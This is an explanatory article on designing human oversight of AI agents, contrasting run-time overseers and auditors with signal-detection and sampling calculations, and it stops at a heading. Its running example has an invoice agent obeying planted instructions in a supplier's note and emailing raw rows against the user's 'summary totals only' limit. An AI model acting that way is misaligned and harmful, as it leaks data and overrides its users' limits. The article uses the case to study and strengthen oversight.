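# Human factors of AI oversight: designing for run-time overseers and for auditors

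## Run-time overseers and auditors: definitions and basic concepts

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines, and how to design equipment and jobs that suit them. Much of its research concerns people who supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Researchers now apply it to people who oversee artificial intelligence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when necessary to reduce a risk.

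A run-time overseer monitors an AI system in operation and can intervene before an output or action takes effect. An auditor examines the system's records after its outputs have taken effect, and can change only what the system does next. The auditor may work for the organisation that runs the system or for someone else. Writers often use "human oversight" to mean only run-time oversight, which *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes as the narrower sense of the term.

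Run-time overseers and auditors also use different equipment. A run-time overseer has an operator display, meaning the screen, alerts and controls used during operation. An auditor has an audit tool, which is software for searching, sampling, reading and annotating stored records. It is hard to say whether designers need to build the two separately, partly because the boundary between the two jobs is not where most people would first assume.

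### An agent that reconciles invoices

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as email or a spreadsheet. A good running example is the office agent that Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. It reconciles supplier invoices and emails the results to an outside accountant. The user has told it to send "summary totals only".

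Before each email leaves, the agent issues an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse its next action. One employee answers these prompts, and she is the run-time overseer. At the end of the month a colleague opens the log, the stored collection of traces and system events. A trace is the ordered record of one run of the agent: messages, tool calls, results and any recorded reasoning. He reviews a month of them, and he is the auditor. (Hossain and colleagues call the recipient of the emails an "external auditor", but the accountant audits the company's books and has nothing to do with checking the agent.)

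Suppose a supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them. It copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, then requests permission to email the file to the accountant. The company permits the tool, the recipient is on the approved list and the file name is unremarkable. The email is forbidden only because of where the attachment's contents came from, which is recorded several steps earlier in the trace. If the employee sees only the next action, she has no reason to refuse. Her colleague will see the whole trace, but only after the accountant has received the invoice rows.

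### Before or after the output takes effect

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes run-time overseers from auditors by whether a person can intervene before the particular output takes effect. The amount of time that has passed does not matter.

Suppose the agent drafts forty emails during the day and none is sent until the employee has reviewed the batch at five o'clock. She is a run-time overseer, even though she may read the first draft eight hours after the agent wrote it, because she can still stop any of the emails. Baum and Laux call this arrangement "synchronous with latency". They class a weekly log review as asynchronous, even if it starts ten minutes after the last email was sent, because the reviewer can only affect later emails, by adjusting the agent's settings or having its developer retrain it.

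They add an anticipatory mode, in which a person sets limits before the system operates and revises them based on how it behaves. The user's "summary totals only" is such a limit, provided the user later checks how the system behaved.

The five o'clock batch shows that a job title alone does not determine the right screen design. People with the power to prevent harm usually work under time pressure, but here the employee does not. She might well do better with something close to an audit tool, with search and a full trace, than with a display built for snap decisions. The case for separate designs therefore has to rest on how much time and information a person has, as well as on her role.

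Applying the test also requires deciding what counts as the output. By the time the approval prompt appears, the agent has already written the raw rows into report.csv, so the employee can still stop the email but can't prevent the file from being written. Baum and Laux accept that the answer depends on how one divides up the process. Their example is a car in which the driver's role differs by function. The car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks a route that the driver can override, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene.

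*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) counts undoing a faulty decision as a form of oversight. An auditor who finds a wrong payment and gets the bank to return it is still an auditor by the timing test, because the payment had already taken effect. But he has changed more than the agent's next run, so the phrase "can change only what it does next" slightly understates what an auditor can do.

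### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux mainly distinguish human involvement by whether a process needs a person's contribution to produce an effective output. If it does, the person is a gate and their involvement is constitutive. A person is a switch, and their involvement corrective, when the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux keep the familiar phrases "human in the loop" for the gate and "human on the loop" for the switch, but define them by this causal difference because disciplines use the phrases in incompatible ways.

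The boundary falls between levels 5 and 6 of a scale of automation that Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. This is one more step on the scale, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of causal role the human has.

The approval prompt in the invoice office is a gate. If the agent instead announced each email and sent it after sixty seconds unless the employee pressed stop, the stop button would be a switch. While she is at lunch, emails wait for her approval if the control is a gate, but go out without her review if it is a switch.

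Approving every email does not by itself make an employee an overseer in Baum and Laux's strict sense. They reserve the term for a corrective role, held by someone who has been systematically prepared and is in a position to monitor consciously and intervene to reduce risks substantially. Someone who has to click "approve" and does so without looking is just carrying out a step in the process. The term "run-time overseer" is deliberately broader and covers both the gate and the switch, because either can stop an email before it leaves. But the stricter definition helps avoid the mistake of counting clicks as oversight, and it also bears on legal duties.

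One person can hold both roles. The employee might have to authorise each email and also be responsible for noticing when the agent starts to misbehave. Baum and Laux see a conflict of interest here, because the person who keeps the process moving is poorly placed to stand back from it. They propose either putting a structurally independent person at another level of the organisation or building the system to show when the operator's judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark.

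An overseer at a switch who watches but does not intervene makes no causal difference to the email. Baum and Laux argue that her watching still has value, because she would have stopped a defective email. But if a log records only interventions, an auditor can use it to judge the agent but not the overseer, since it looks the same whether she read every email carefully or read none.

### Real-time, systemic and compliance layers

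Gaube and colleagues instead divide oversight into three layers by the purpose of the intervention. Real-time oversight halts, modifies or overrides single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system, or changes the work around it. Their example is a designer who monitors many cases for model drift, a change in the system's performance over time. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer requires retraining because of patient reports. People at each layer repeat the same loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and they can pass problems they cannot handle to another layer.

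The real-time layer mostly corresponds to run-time overseers and the other layers to auditors, but there are exceptions. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as monitoring "in real-time", although their hospital example concerns what the system will do in future. In their example of a hiring system that scores recorded job interviews, the technician at the systemic layer can shut down the scoring module. If scores are still waiting for release when the technician does this, the technician has acted as a run-time overseer.

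The worked examples give each layer different tools. The hiring manager gets a warning when poor audio or transcription errors make one applicant's score unreliable. The technician gets a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures across groups of applicants. The tools differ even more in air traffic control, where controllers have collision warnings with colours and sounds, while the people who look for systematic faults have unalterable logs, incident replay and software for tracing root causes.

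That is limited support for separate design. Gaube and colleagues drew up these cases to see whether their documentation template was workable, and they did not measure whether people catch more errors with one set of tools than with another. The cases are evidence of what a large group of specialists thinks each job needs.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

A person can hold either role without being effective in it. Sterz and colleagues assume that oversight exists to mitigate risk, and conclude that an oversight person is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

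Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, such as through a working stop button. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard to other people's interests. A hiring manager who must both pick the most promising candidates and guard against unfair scoring may find that the two duties conflict.

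The employee overseeing the invoice agent has plenty of causal power over each email, but poor epistemic access if the prompt shows only the next action. Her colleague can read the whole trace, but his causal power depends on whether anyone changes the agent because of what he finds. Sterz and colleagues say explicitly that a mere observer does not qualify, so an auditor whose reports nobody acts on fails the causal condition, however good his audit tool is.

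Design can also influence intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it in cases they would find hard to explain. Such a rule would give the auditor better records, but it would also give the run-time overseer a reason not to override the system.

On this account, effectiveness is a matter of degree, and the definitions use words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues are deliberately vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts of knowledge and control. As a result, the four conditions can be used to identify weaknesses in a design but not to determine which of two displays is better. That comparison requires experiments, which have their own terminology.

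### Terms from psychology

Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. At the approval prompt, the employee would have to see that report.csv is attached, understand that it came from raw invoice rows, and anticipate that the accountant will receive them. Critics say the idea can become circular when investigators infer from a bad response that someone lost awareness, then use that loss to explain the response.

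The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they keep watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its laboratory study to Norman Mackworth, who in 1948 found a robust decline after the first half hour. Researchers still dispute whether watchers become worse at telling signals from non-signals, become more reluctant to report them, or stop paying attention for stretches.

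Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the automation raised no alarm. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with reliable systems, where it is rational to turn one's attention to other tasks. Auditors can have this bias too, since an audit tool may use AI to choose which traces they read.

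Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to see it as more foreseeable than it was. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) describes it in terms of probability: people who know what happened rate it as having been more likely than people who don't. An auditor who already knows that invoice rows leaked will see the supplier's note as an obvious warning sign. Outcome bias is closely related. *Investigators are human too* gives an example from patient safety, in which reviewers assigned staff more responsibility when the harm was more severe.

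The remaining terms come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide under uncertainty whether a signal is present. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The hit rate is the share of bad cases that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that the reviewer flags. Neither rate means much alone, because an employee who rejects every email has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

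Hit and false-alarm rates together can also help to diagnose a decline in detection. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that if hits fall because a person has become worse at telling good from bad, false alarms rise, but if hits fall because the person now wants stronger evidence before speaking up, false alarms fall too. If there were hardly any false alarms at the start, the two explanations are impossible to tell apart, and they think that many vigilance experiments have this defect.

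The base rate is the share of all cases that are actually bad. It affects how people respond. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, the share of trials containing a target ranged from 2% to 36%, and observers produced more hits and more false alarms when it was higher. The base rate also affects what share of a reviewer's flags are correct, even if the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval prompts, half of the proposed actions were unsafe. An invoice agent that a company kept in use would misbehave far less often, so hit rates from such a study probably overstate how well an employee who sees one bad email a month would do.

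## Theory: what each role must know and how much time it has

The employee at the approval prompt and her colleague with the log are both trying to find out whether the agent has done something wrong. She has to find out before the email goes out, while he has no such deadline but has to work out what the agent tends to do from a month of traces. Most differences between a good operator display and a good audit tool follow from her deadline and the volume of traces he has to review.

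### The overseer's time budget

Nuclear regulators have a well-developed way of checking whether a person can act in time. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) applies it to workers who must operate equipment by hand after a fire. The available time runs from when a cue appears to when harm would occur if nobody acted. It must cover both diagnosis time, when the worker examines the data and decides what to do, and implementation time, when the worker carries out the action and checks that it worked.

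For someone overseeing an AI agent it helps to count noticing separately, because she may be looking at another window when the cue appears. The condition is then:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the action takes effect

In one version of the invoice office, the agent announces each email and sends it after 60 seconds unless the employee presses stop. If she needs 20 seconds to notice, 25 to understand and 5 to press the button, she has 10 seconds to spare, so the action is feasible in the Commission's sense. But the Commission calls an action reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown only that the action is feasible.

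Even with a ten-second margin, the employee will be too late about one time in four if her total time follows a bell curve with an average of 50 seconds and a standard deviation of 15. In later work on human error, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a laboratory examine ways to estimate the probability that the time required exceeds the time available.

The 2007 guidance calls for extra time because conditions vary, drills leave things out and people differ. A simple analysis is enough under the guidance when workers have several hours and the task is straightforward. When they have tens of minutes at most and the task is complicated, the analysis must be far more rigorous, and a plain yes or no may be impossible. The employee has far less time, only sixty seconds, but pressing stop doesn't involve crossing a building in breathing apparatus, as a task in a power station might.

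If the sum exceeds the time available, designers could have the display raise an alert earlier, when the agent reads the supplier's note, several steps before it drafts the email. This would cause more false alarms, since most odd notes don't lead to a problem. Designers can also remove diagnosis from the sum. The Commission distinguishes reactive actions, which need a diagnosis, from preventive ones, which workers take as soon as they have located the fire. The office equivalent is a standing rule that the employee holds any attachment built from raw invoice rows and works out the reason afterwards.

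Sometimes no display design can make run-time oversight work. The American nuclear standard summarised in GlobalSpec's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) sets time criteria for deciding whether a safety action may be left to an operator or must be automatic. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives fuel injection in a car as a case where only limits set in advance can work. It also argues that when a language model changes code in a complex system, people often cannot tell what the change will do, even with more time, so watching it happen is not meaningful oversight.

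A gate replaces the deadline for a single action with a limit on workload. Each email can wait as long as the employee needs, but others queue behind it. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and she must approve each one in an eight-hour shift, she has 14.4 seconds per action if she takes no breaks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the general point that the demands of real-time oversight often exceed people's ability to keep up.

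### What to show in fourteen seconds

To make an uninformative approval prompt useful, the display has to select parts of the trace, because the whole trace would take too long to read. If each trace takes three minutes, reading them for 2,000 actions a day takes 100 hours, or the full shifts of twelve or thirteen people.

Gaube and colleagues give three preconditions of successful monitoring that help with the selection: the relevant information has to be available, the person has to detect it, and they have to interpret it correctly. They add that a cue that originates far from the point of failure may need a clear mapping to it. The report.csv case has this problem because the cue is the origin of the rows and the failure is the email. A better prompt would connect the two by stating that the file contains rows copied from the invoice table and that the user has allowed only summary totals.

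An agent that has followed planted instructions may well mislabel its attachment as a totals report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that a human in the loop helps only if she can "independently see into the loop", so the display should take the file's origin from the system's own record of data movements, not from the agent's description. The paper also warns of anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

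Detection depends on layout and time. Gaube and colleagues list poorly designed interfaces and insufficient presentation time among the obstacles, and suggest alerts and prioritisation. If all 2,000 prompts have the same four grey lines, the employee has to read every one to find the mismatch. She would do better if the prompt highlighted only the conflict with the user's limit.

How the employee interprets what she sees depends on her background. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the job usually goes either to subject-matter experts or to people trained to detect AI failures. The employee knows invoices, but she may never have heard of planted instructions, and a warning phrased as "possible prompt injection" would mean little to her.

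An overseer's knowledge is useful only if they can still act on it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it notification rather than control when an agent asks only after committing an irreversible action. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may also fail when agents take irreversible actions. For these actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends confirmation prompts, undo where it is technically possible, and adjustable limits on what the agent may do alone. It also proposes that holding an action should suspend only the steps that depend on it. The agent could go on reconciling other invoices while one email waits, so the employee can take longer to decide without stopping the other work.

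She also needs an option between approving and refusing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a work on testing how well people use AI, counts refusing an email that breaks no written rule as a false alarm. She should instead raise the matter with the person whose decision it is, so the prompt should have a button that holds the email and asks the user who set the limit.

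### Two harmful actions among 2,000

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's actions is harmful, and the employee has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. For N actions a day, with a share p harmful, a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, the expected numbers are:

harmful actions caught = N × p × H = 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 1.6

false alarms = N × (1 − p) × F = 2,000 × 0.999 × 0.1 = 199.8

On average, she catches 1.6 of the 2 harmful actions and wrongly flags about 200 good ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If she spends two minutes on each flag, resolving them all takes nearly seven hours, on top of the time she needs to look at all 2,000 actions.

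These figures are averages over many days. They hold only if both rates stay the same regardless of the base rate and how long she has been working, which laboratory studies give reason to doubt. If the rates do stay the same, and her chance of catching each harmful action is independent of the others, she will let at least one through on 36% of the days that have exactly two.

Asking her to be more careful is not much of a fix. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell bad cases from good ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence she wants before flagging. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the usual formula for sensitivity:

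d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. For the employee, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. If she required less evidence, her hits and false alarms would both rise, but d′ would stay the same.

The best criterion depends on costs. If the aim is to minimise total expected cost, she should flag an action when the evidence is at least β times as likely from a bad action as from a good one, where:

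β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the optimal β is 999. Under the standard assumption of two bell curves of equal width, someone with her sensitivity would then do best to approve almost everything and stop only about one harmful action in seventy. Her actual rates correspond to a β of about 1.6, which makes sense only if a miss is roughly 600 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true of leaked invoice data. But a sensible person who feels the harm of every delayed email, and none of the harm of a leak, will drift towards approving everything.

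Better information or fewer prompts would help. If a line about the file's origin cut her false-alarm rate to 1% without changing her hit rate, she would have 20 false alarms instead of 200. Alternatively, suppose only 100 of the 2,000 actions send data outside the company, including both harmful ones, and the office prompts her only for those. She then has almost five minutes per action and about ten false alarms, and about one flag in seven is correct. But the filter creates a new risk, because nobody will look at a harmful action that stays inside the company until the auditor does.

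### How many runs the auditor has to read

Assume that the agent's 2,000 daily actions make up 100 runs, so that a month of twenty working days leaves 2,000 traces. The auditor wants to know whether the agent ever obeys instructions planted in supplier notes. Suppose it does so in 1 run in 200. If he reads n runs chosen at random, the chance that none of them shows the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a probability C of seeing it at least once, he needs:

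n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 597.6

He would need to read 598 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one example. Dividing 3 by p gives a close approximation, 600. At five minutes a trace, the reading would take about fifty hours, and he would find three examples on average.

The formula assumes that every run in the log has the same chance of selection. If he draws all 598 runs from the first two weeks and the planted note arrived in the third, none of them can show its effects. The formula also assumes that the log is very large. If it held 2,000 traces, ten of them affected, he would need to read only 517. A more doubtful assumption is that he recognises the behaviour every time he reads a trace containing it. If he spots it only 80% of the time, he needs 748 traces rather than 598.

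Reading more cannot always make up for not knowing what a failure looks like. Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who miss things because they are fallible from reviewers who lack the understanding to find a given type of failure. Further review can help the first group but not the second. An auditor who does not know that a supplier's note can carry instructions will notice only that some emails are untidy, even after reading all 2,000 traces.

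The employee's work also changes what the auditor finds. If she refuses everything she flags, roughly 1,800 actions a day take effect, of which only 0.4 are harmful, or about 1 in 4,500. An auditor who samples only completed actions would need to check about 13,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action. If the log also keeps the actions she refused, he can start with those, where 1 in 126 is harmful. An organisation that deletes refused actions because they had no effect loses most of its evidence about how the agent misbehaves.

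Some problems are visible only across several traces. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, the decision is defensible, because the slot is taken or the topic is peripheral. Over a week, though, it disproportionately turns away students who want supervision, a pattern she would never have endorsed. No approval prompt, however well designed, would have revealed this.

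Fairness in hiring has the same structure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% minimum. No single rejection is evidence of this disparity, and even twenty applicants are weak evidence, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer needs many more cases before the ratio is meaningful, and someone deciding on one applicant at a time doesn't see those cases together.

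### From a pile of traces to a finding

Auditors can learn from random sampling that something happens, but to find out why, they have to do what researchers call sensemaking. In *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993) define this as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer task-specific questions. They focus on how people choose and change representations to reduce the time and effort the work takes. For example, an auditor may notice something within a minute in a table of emails sorted by supplier that he would miss with forty traces open.

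Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed the best-known model of the process from studies of intelligence analysts. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes it as two loops. In the foraging loop, analysts look for information, filter it, read it and extract what matters. In the sensemaking loop, they build and revise a mental model that best fits the evidence. They alternate between working from data to theory and from theory to data.

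In the usual diagram of the model, material passes through six stages, each more structured and more laborious than the last: raw sources, a "shoebox" of possibly relevant items, an evidence file, a schema that organises the evidence, hypotheses, and a presentation. In the invoice office, the log is the raw source. The auditor's shoebox might be every run in which the agent emailed the accountant an attachment. His evidence file records, for each of these runs, where the attachment's contents came from and what the agent had read beforehand. A timeline by supplier can be his schema.

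He now has at least three hypotheses. The agent may have obeyed a planted note, it may have misunderstood "summary totals only", or someone may have changed the spreadsheet template so that the totals file includes raw rows. Each needs a different fix. If raw rows also went out in runs where the agent read no supplier note, the planted note cannot be the only cause, and he has to go back to the log to check when the template changed.

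People are not naturally good at this last step, because they tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. To counter that bias, Pirolli tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method in which the analyst draws up a matrix of hypotheses against evidence and tries to disprove each hypothesis instead of confirming a favourite. In one study he reviews, everyone showed confirmation bias, but users of the method distorted the evidence less, and non-experts benefited more than experts. Putting the matrix on a computer did not change how much evidence people considered or how many hypotheses they generated. A collaborative version helped groups with mixed opinions more than like-minded groups, but the mixed groups did no better than people working alone.

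So an audit tool should let people search, collect and compare, but displaying a hypothesis matrix does not guarantee better inference. The model has a modest basis. Pirolli calls the diagram "notional", and the interviews reported alongside it covered ten military analysts. Like auditors, these analysts did not typically make decisions as part of their work, but wrote reports that someone else acted on. An auditor's finding has to persuade a person who has not read the traces, so the tool should let the auditor attach the passages that support it.

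### Information needs by role

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, asked what different people need in order to understand a machine learning system. Their "operators" give the system inputs and receive its outputs, their "executors" make decisions informed by it, and their "examiners" audit or investigate it. The employee in the invoice office is both an operator and an executor, and her colleague is an examiner.

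Tomsett and colleagues separate explanation, which concerns the cause of a particular output, from transparency, which concerns the system's internal workings and training data. Operators and executors mainly need explanations. Examiners need both, and because they review past decisions, the system must either store its decisions with their explanations or be able to regenerate the same explanations later. An examiner may also want to change an input and see whether the output changes, which works only if the system responds as it would have when it made the original decision.

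This is harder for an agent than for the systems of 2018, most of which turned one input into one prediction. To replay the invoice run without the supplier's note, the auditor needs the same model version, the same instructions, and the mailbox and spreadsheet as they were that morning. Even then, the agent may take a different path by chance, so he needs several replays with the note and several without it.

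The following needs come from combining these roles with Gaube and colleagues' preconditions. Context depends mostly on what information is available, the unit of analysis determines what a person can detect, and explanation helps with interpretation.

| | Run-time overseer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Time horizon** | Seconds or minutes at a switch; at a gate, the working day divided by the number of prompts | Days to months, limited by reading hours |
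| **Unit of analysis** | One proposed action and the few earlier steps that bear on it | Whole runs, then patterns across many runs, including refused actions |
| **Context** | The user's limits, the origin of the data, the recipient, whether anyone can undo the action | Full traces, model version and settings at the time, what the overseer saw and did, comparable runs |
| **Explanation** | Why the agent proposes this action and which limit it may break, legible at a glance | Why the behaviour occurs and under what conditions, with stored explanations and replays |
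| **Controls** | Allow, refuse, hold, ask the user, stop the agent | Search, sample, compare, annotate, replay, and a route to someone who can change the system |
| **Output** | A decision about this action | A finding with its evidence, an estimated frequency and a proposed change |

This account is derived from theory, and parts of it are guesswork. Tomsett and colleagues built their roles by discussing scenarios and called the result a first draft. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based frameworks in general as too coarse, and for treating roles as fairly static when one person may play several. It also observes that auditors, like developers, may want detail about single cases. This is right, because the patterns an auditor looks for consist of single cases, and he will have to examine some of them.

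### Could one interface serve both?

Baum and Laux write that real-time monitoring and later review "differ in latency, but not in kind". In both, a person observes what the system does, judges whether a decision was acceptable, and corrects it when necessary. Gaube and colleagues also apply one loop to every layer of oversight. A sceptic of separate designs could conclude that an audit tool is just an operator display without the deadline, and that a company could build one interface for both monitoring and review.

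Older theory offers some support for giving run-time overseers and auditors the same equipment. Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which Baum and colleagues apply to AI agents, gives a single supervisor five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. The employee overseeing the AI at run time monitors and intervenes, and the auditor learns from the result. If one person can do all five, it seems odd to insist on separate equipment for learning from the result.

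But Baum and Laux also explain why the slogan is overstated. Someone who intervenes in time affects what happens to that email, while a later reviewer can only affect the process. The two therefore need evidence for different conclusions, even when they look at the same trace.

To refuse the email with report.csv attached, the employee needs to know that the file contains raw rows and that the user forbade sending them. She doesn't need to know how often this happens or who is at fault. If she refuses the email by mistake, it goes out late.

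Her colleague might propose that the agent never attach a file containing supplier data. Before anyone adopts that rule, he should know whether it would have stopped the ten bad runs and how many of the other 1,990 it would have blocked. A mistake in the rule would affect every run from tomorrow onwards. She can make her decision from one trace, but he almost always needs more, however long he spends studying that one.

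If the employee and the auditor swapped tools, the employee would again have 100 hours of reading a day. The auditor would get 40,000 approval prompts a month, one after another, with no way to sort them by supplier.

The sceptic is still right that the employee and the auditor don't need separate products, and giving them separate stores of data would be a mistake. The auditor has to be able to see the prompt exactly as the employee saw it, or he cannot tell whether she was careless or the display left out what she needed. When she has time, as with the batch of drafts she reviews at five o'clock, she should be able to open the full trace and search it. The theory supports a different opening screen and different controls for each job, on top of shared records. It gives no estimate of how many more errors people would catch that way.

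Shared records also let one role use what the other produces. Baum and colleagues propose that the person responsible for an agent write down in advance when it must stop and hand over to a human, and revise those conditions after inspecting what it did. If the auditor finds that every leak involved an attachment built from raw rows, such attachments can become a condition for stopping. The employee then gets a prompt for those files instead of for all 2,000 actions.

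## Laboratory studies of people monitoring automation in real time

The calculations for the invoice office assumed that the employee catches 80% of harmful actions, regardless of the time of day or how rare those actions are. Psychologists have tested assumptions of this kind since the 1940s, and most of their results suggest that 80% is too high.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) supplied the argument that connects these experiments. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. But people get good at both tasks by running the process themselves, and automation takes that practice away.

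Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only watched the automation lacks that feel, and has to act on very little information if a fault develops quickly. Bainbridge also thought that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person could, and takes more factors into account, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

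Bainbridge's argument implies that people who only watch an automated system will miss rare faults, stop checking the system once it has worked for a while, and struggle when they have to take over. She reported no experiment of her own.

### Detection over a watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more submarines as their patrols went on, and the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the U.S. National Academies. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

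Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This is an overstatement, since a watcher whose accuracy has fallen by a tenth still catches most signals. But she sensibly recommended an automatic alarm with a sound to detect unlikely faults, so that nobody had to find them by watching a display. In experiments, people generally detect sounds more reliably than visual signals, and they do better still when they see and hear the same signal at once.

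When Mackworth tested rotation, people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests maintained their initial accuracy. Recommendations for particular jobs often rest on less evidence. In a simulation of sentry duty, soldiers became slower to spot pop-up targets over three hours. The researchers suggested limiting the duty to an hour or less, but they extrapolated that limit from the decline and did not test shorter shifts.

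In many of these experiments, watchers' criterion for reporting a signal became stricter, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were, but their sensitivity did not fall. Sensitivity fell mainly in demanding tasks, where signals were faint, events came quickly or the watcher had to compare each event with a standard held in memory. The memory result is another reason for an approval prompt to show the user's limit beside the attachment's contents, so that the employee doesn't have to remember the limit. But the experiments used simple sights and sounds, so applying this result to a written rule is a guess.

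### Rare targets

Even before they tire, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search for a target in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of baggage. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Radiologists show the same pattern. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, reported a study in which radiologists missed 12% of cancers when they read 100 cases in one sitting, half of them with cancer, and 30% in the clinic, where cancer is rare. The difference between the two rates matters more than the 30% itself, which Wolfe warned was not a measure of the hospital's usual performance because the researchers had included many difficult cases.

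In the invoice office, only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. The closest figures for a rate this low come from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the employee's hit rate were also 27%, she would catch about one harmful action every two days, instead of 1.6 a day. This estimate is pessimistic because players of a game have nothing at stake.

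Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often see the target, but only after pressing "absent" out of habit. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and half had a key that reversed their previous answer. When a tool was present in 2% of searches, people without the key missed 31% of the tools and those with it missed 10%.

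For an approval prompt, the equivalent of this remedy is an undo button and a delay of a few seconds before the email is sent. Fleck and Mitroff tested their remedy directly, which most studies in this literature don't do. But when Wolfe's group later used simulated X-rays of bags, participants still missed many rare targets even though they could correct themselves. Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that hasty key presses explain misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Their own participants took less than three seconds, and the employee, with about fourteen seconds per prompt, falls in between.

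Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They measured how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches in which targets appeared on 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. An undo button does little for someone whose mind was wandering. If this explanation is right, breaks and rotation deserve more attention than the layout of the prompt.

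### Planted test cases

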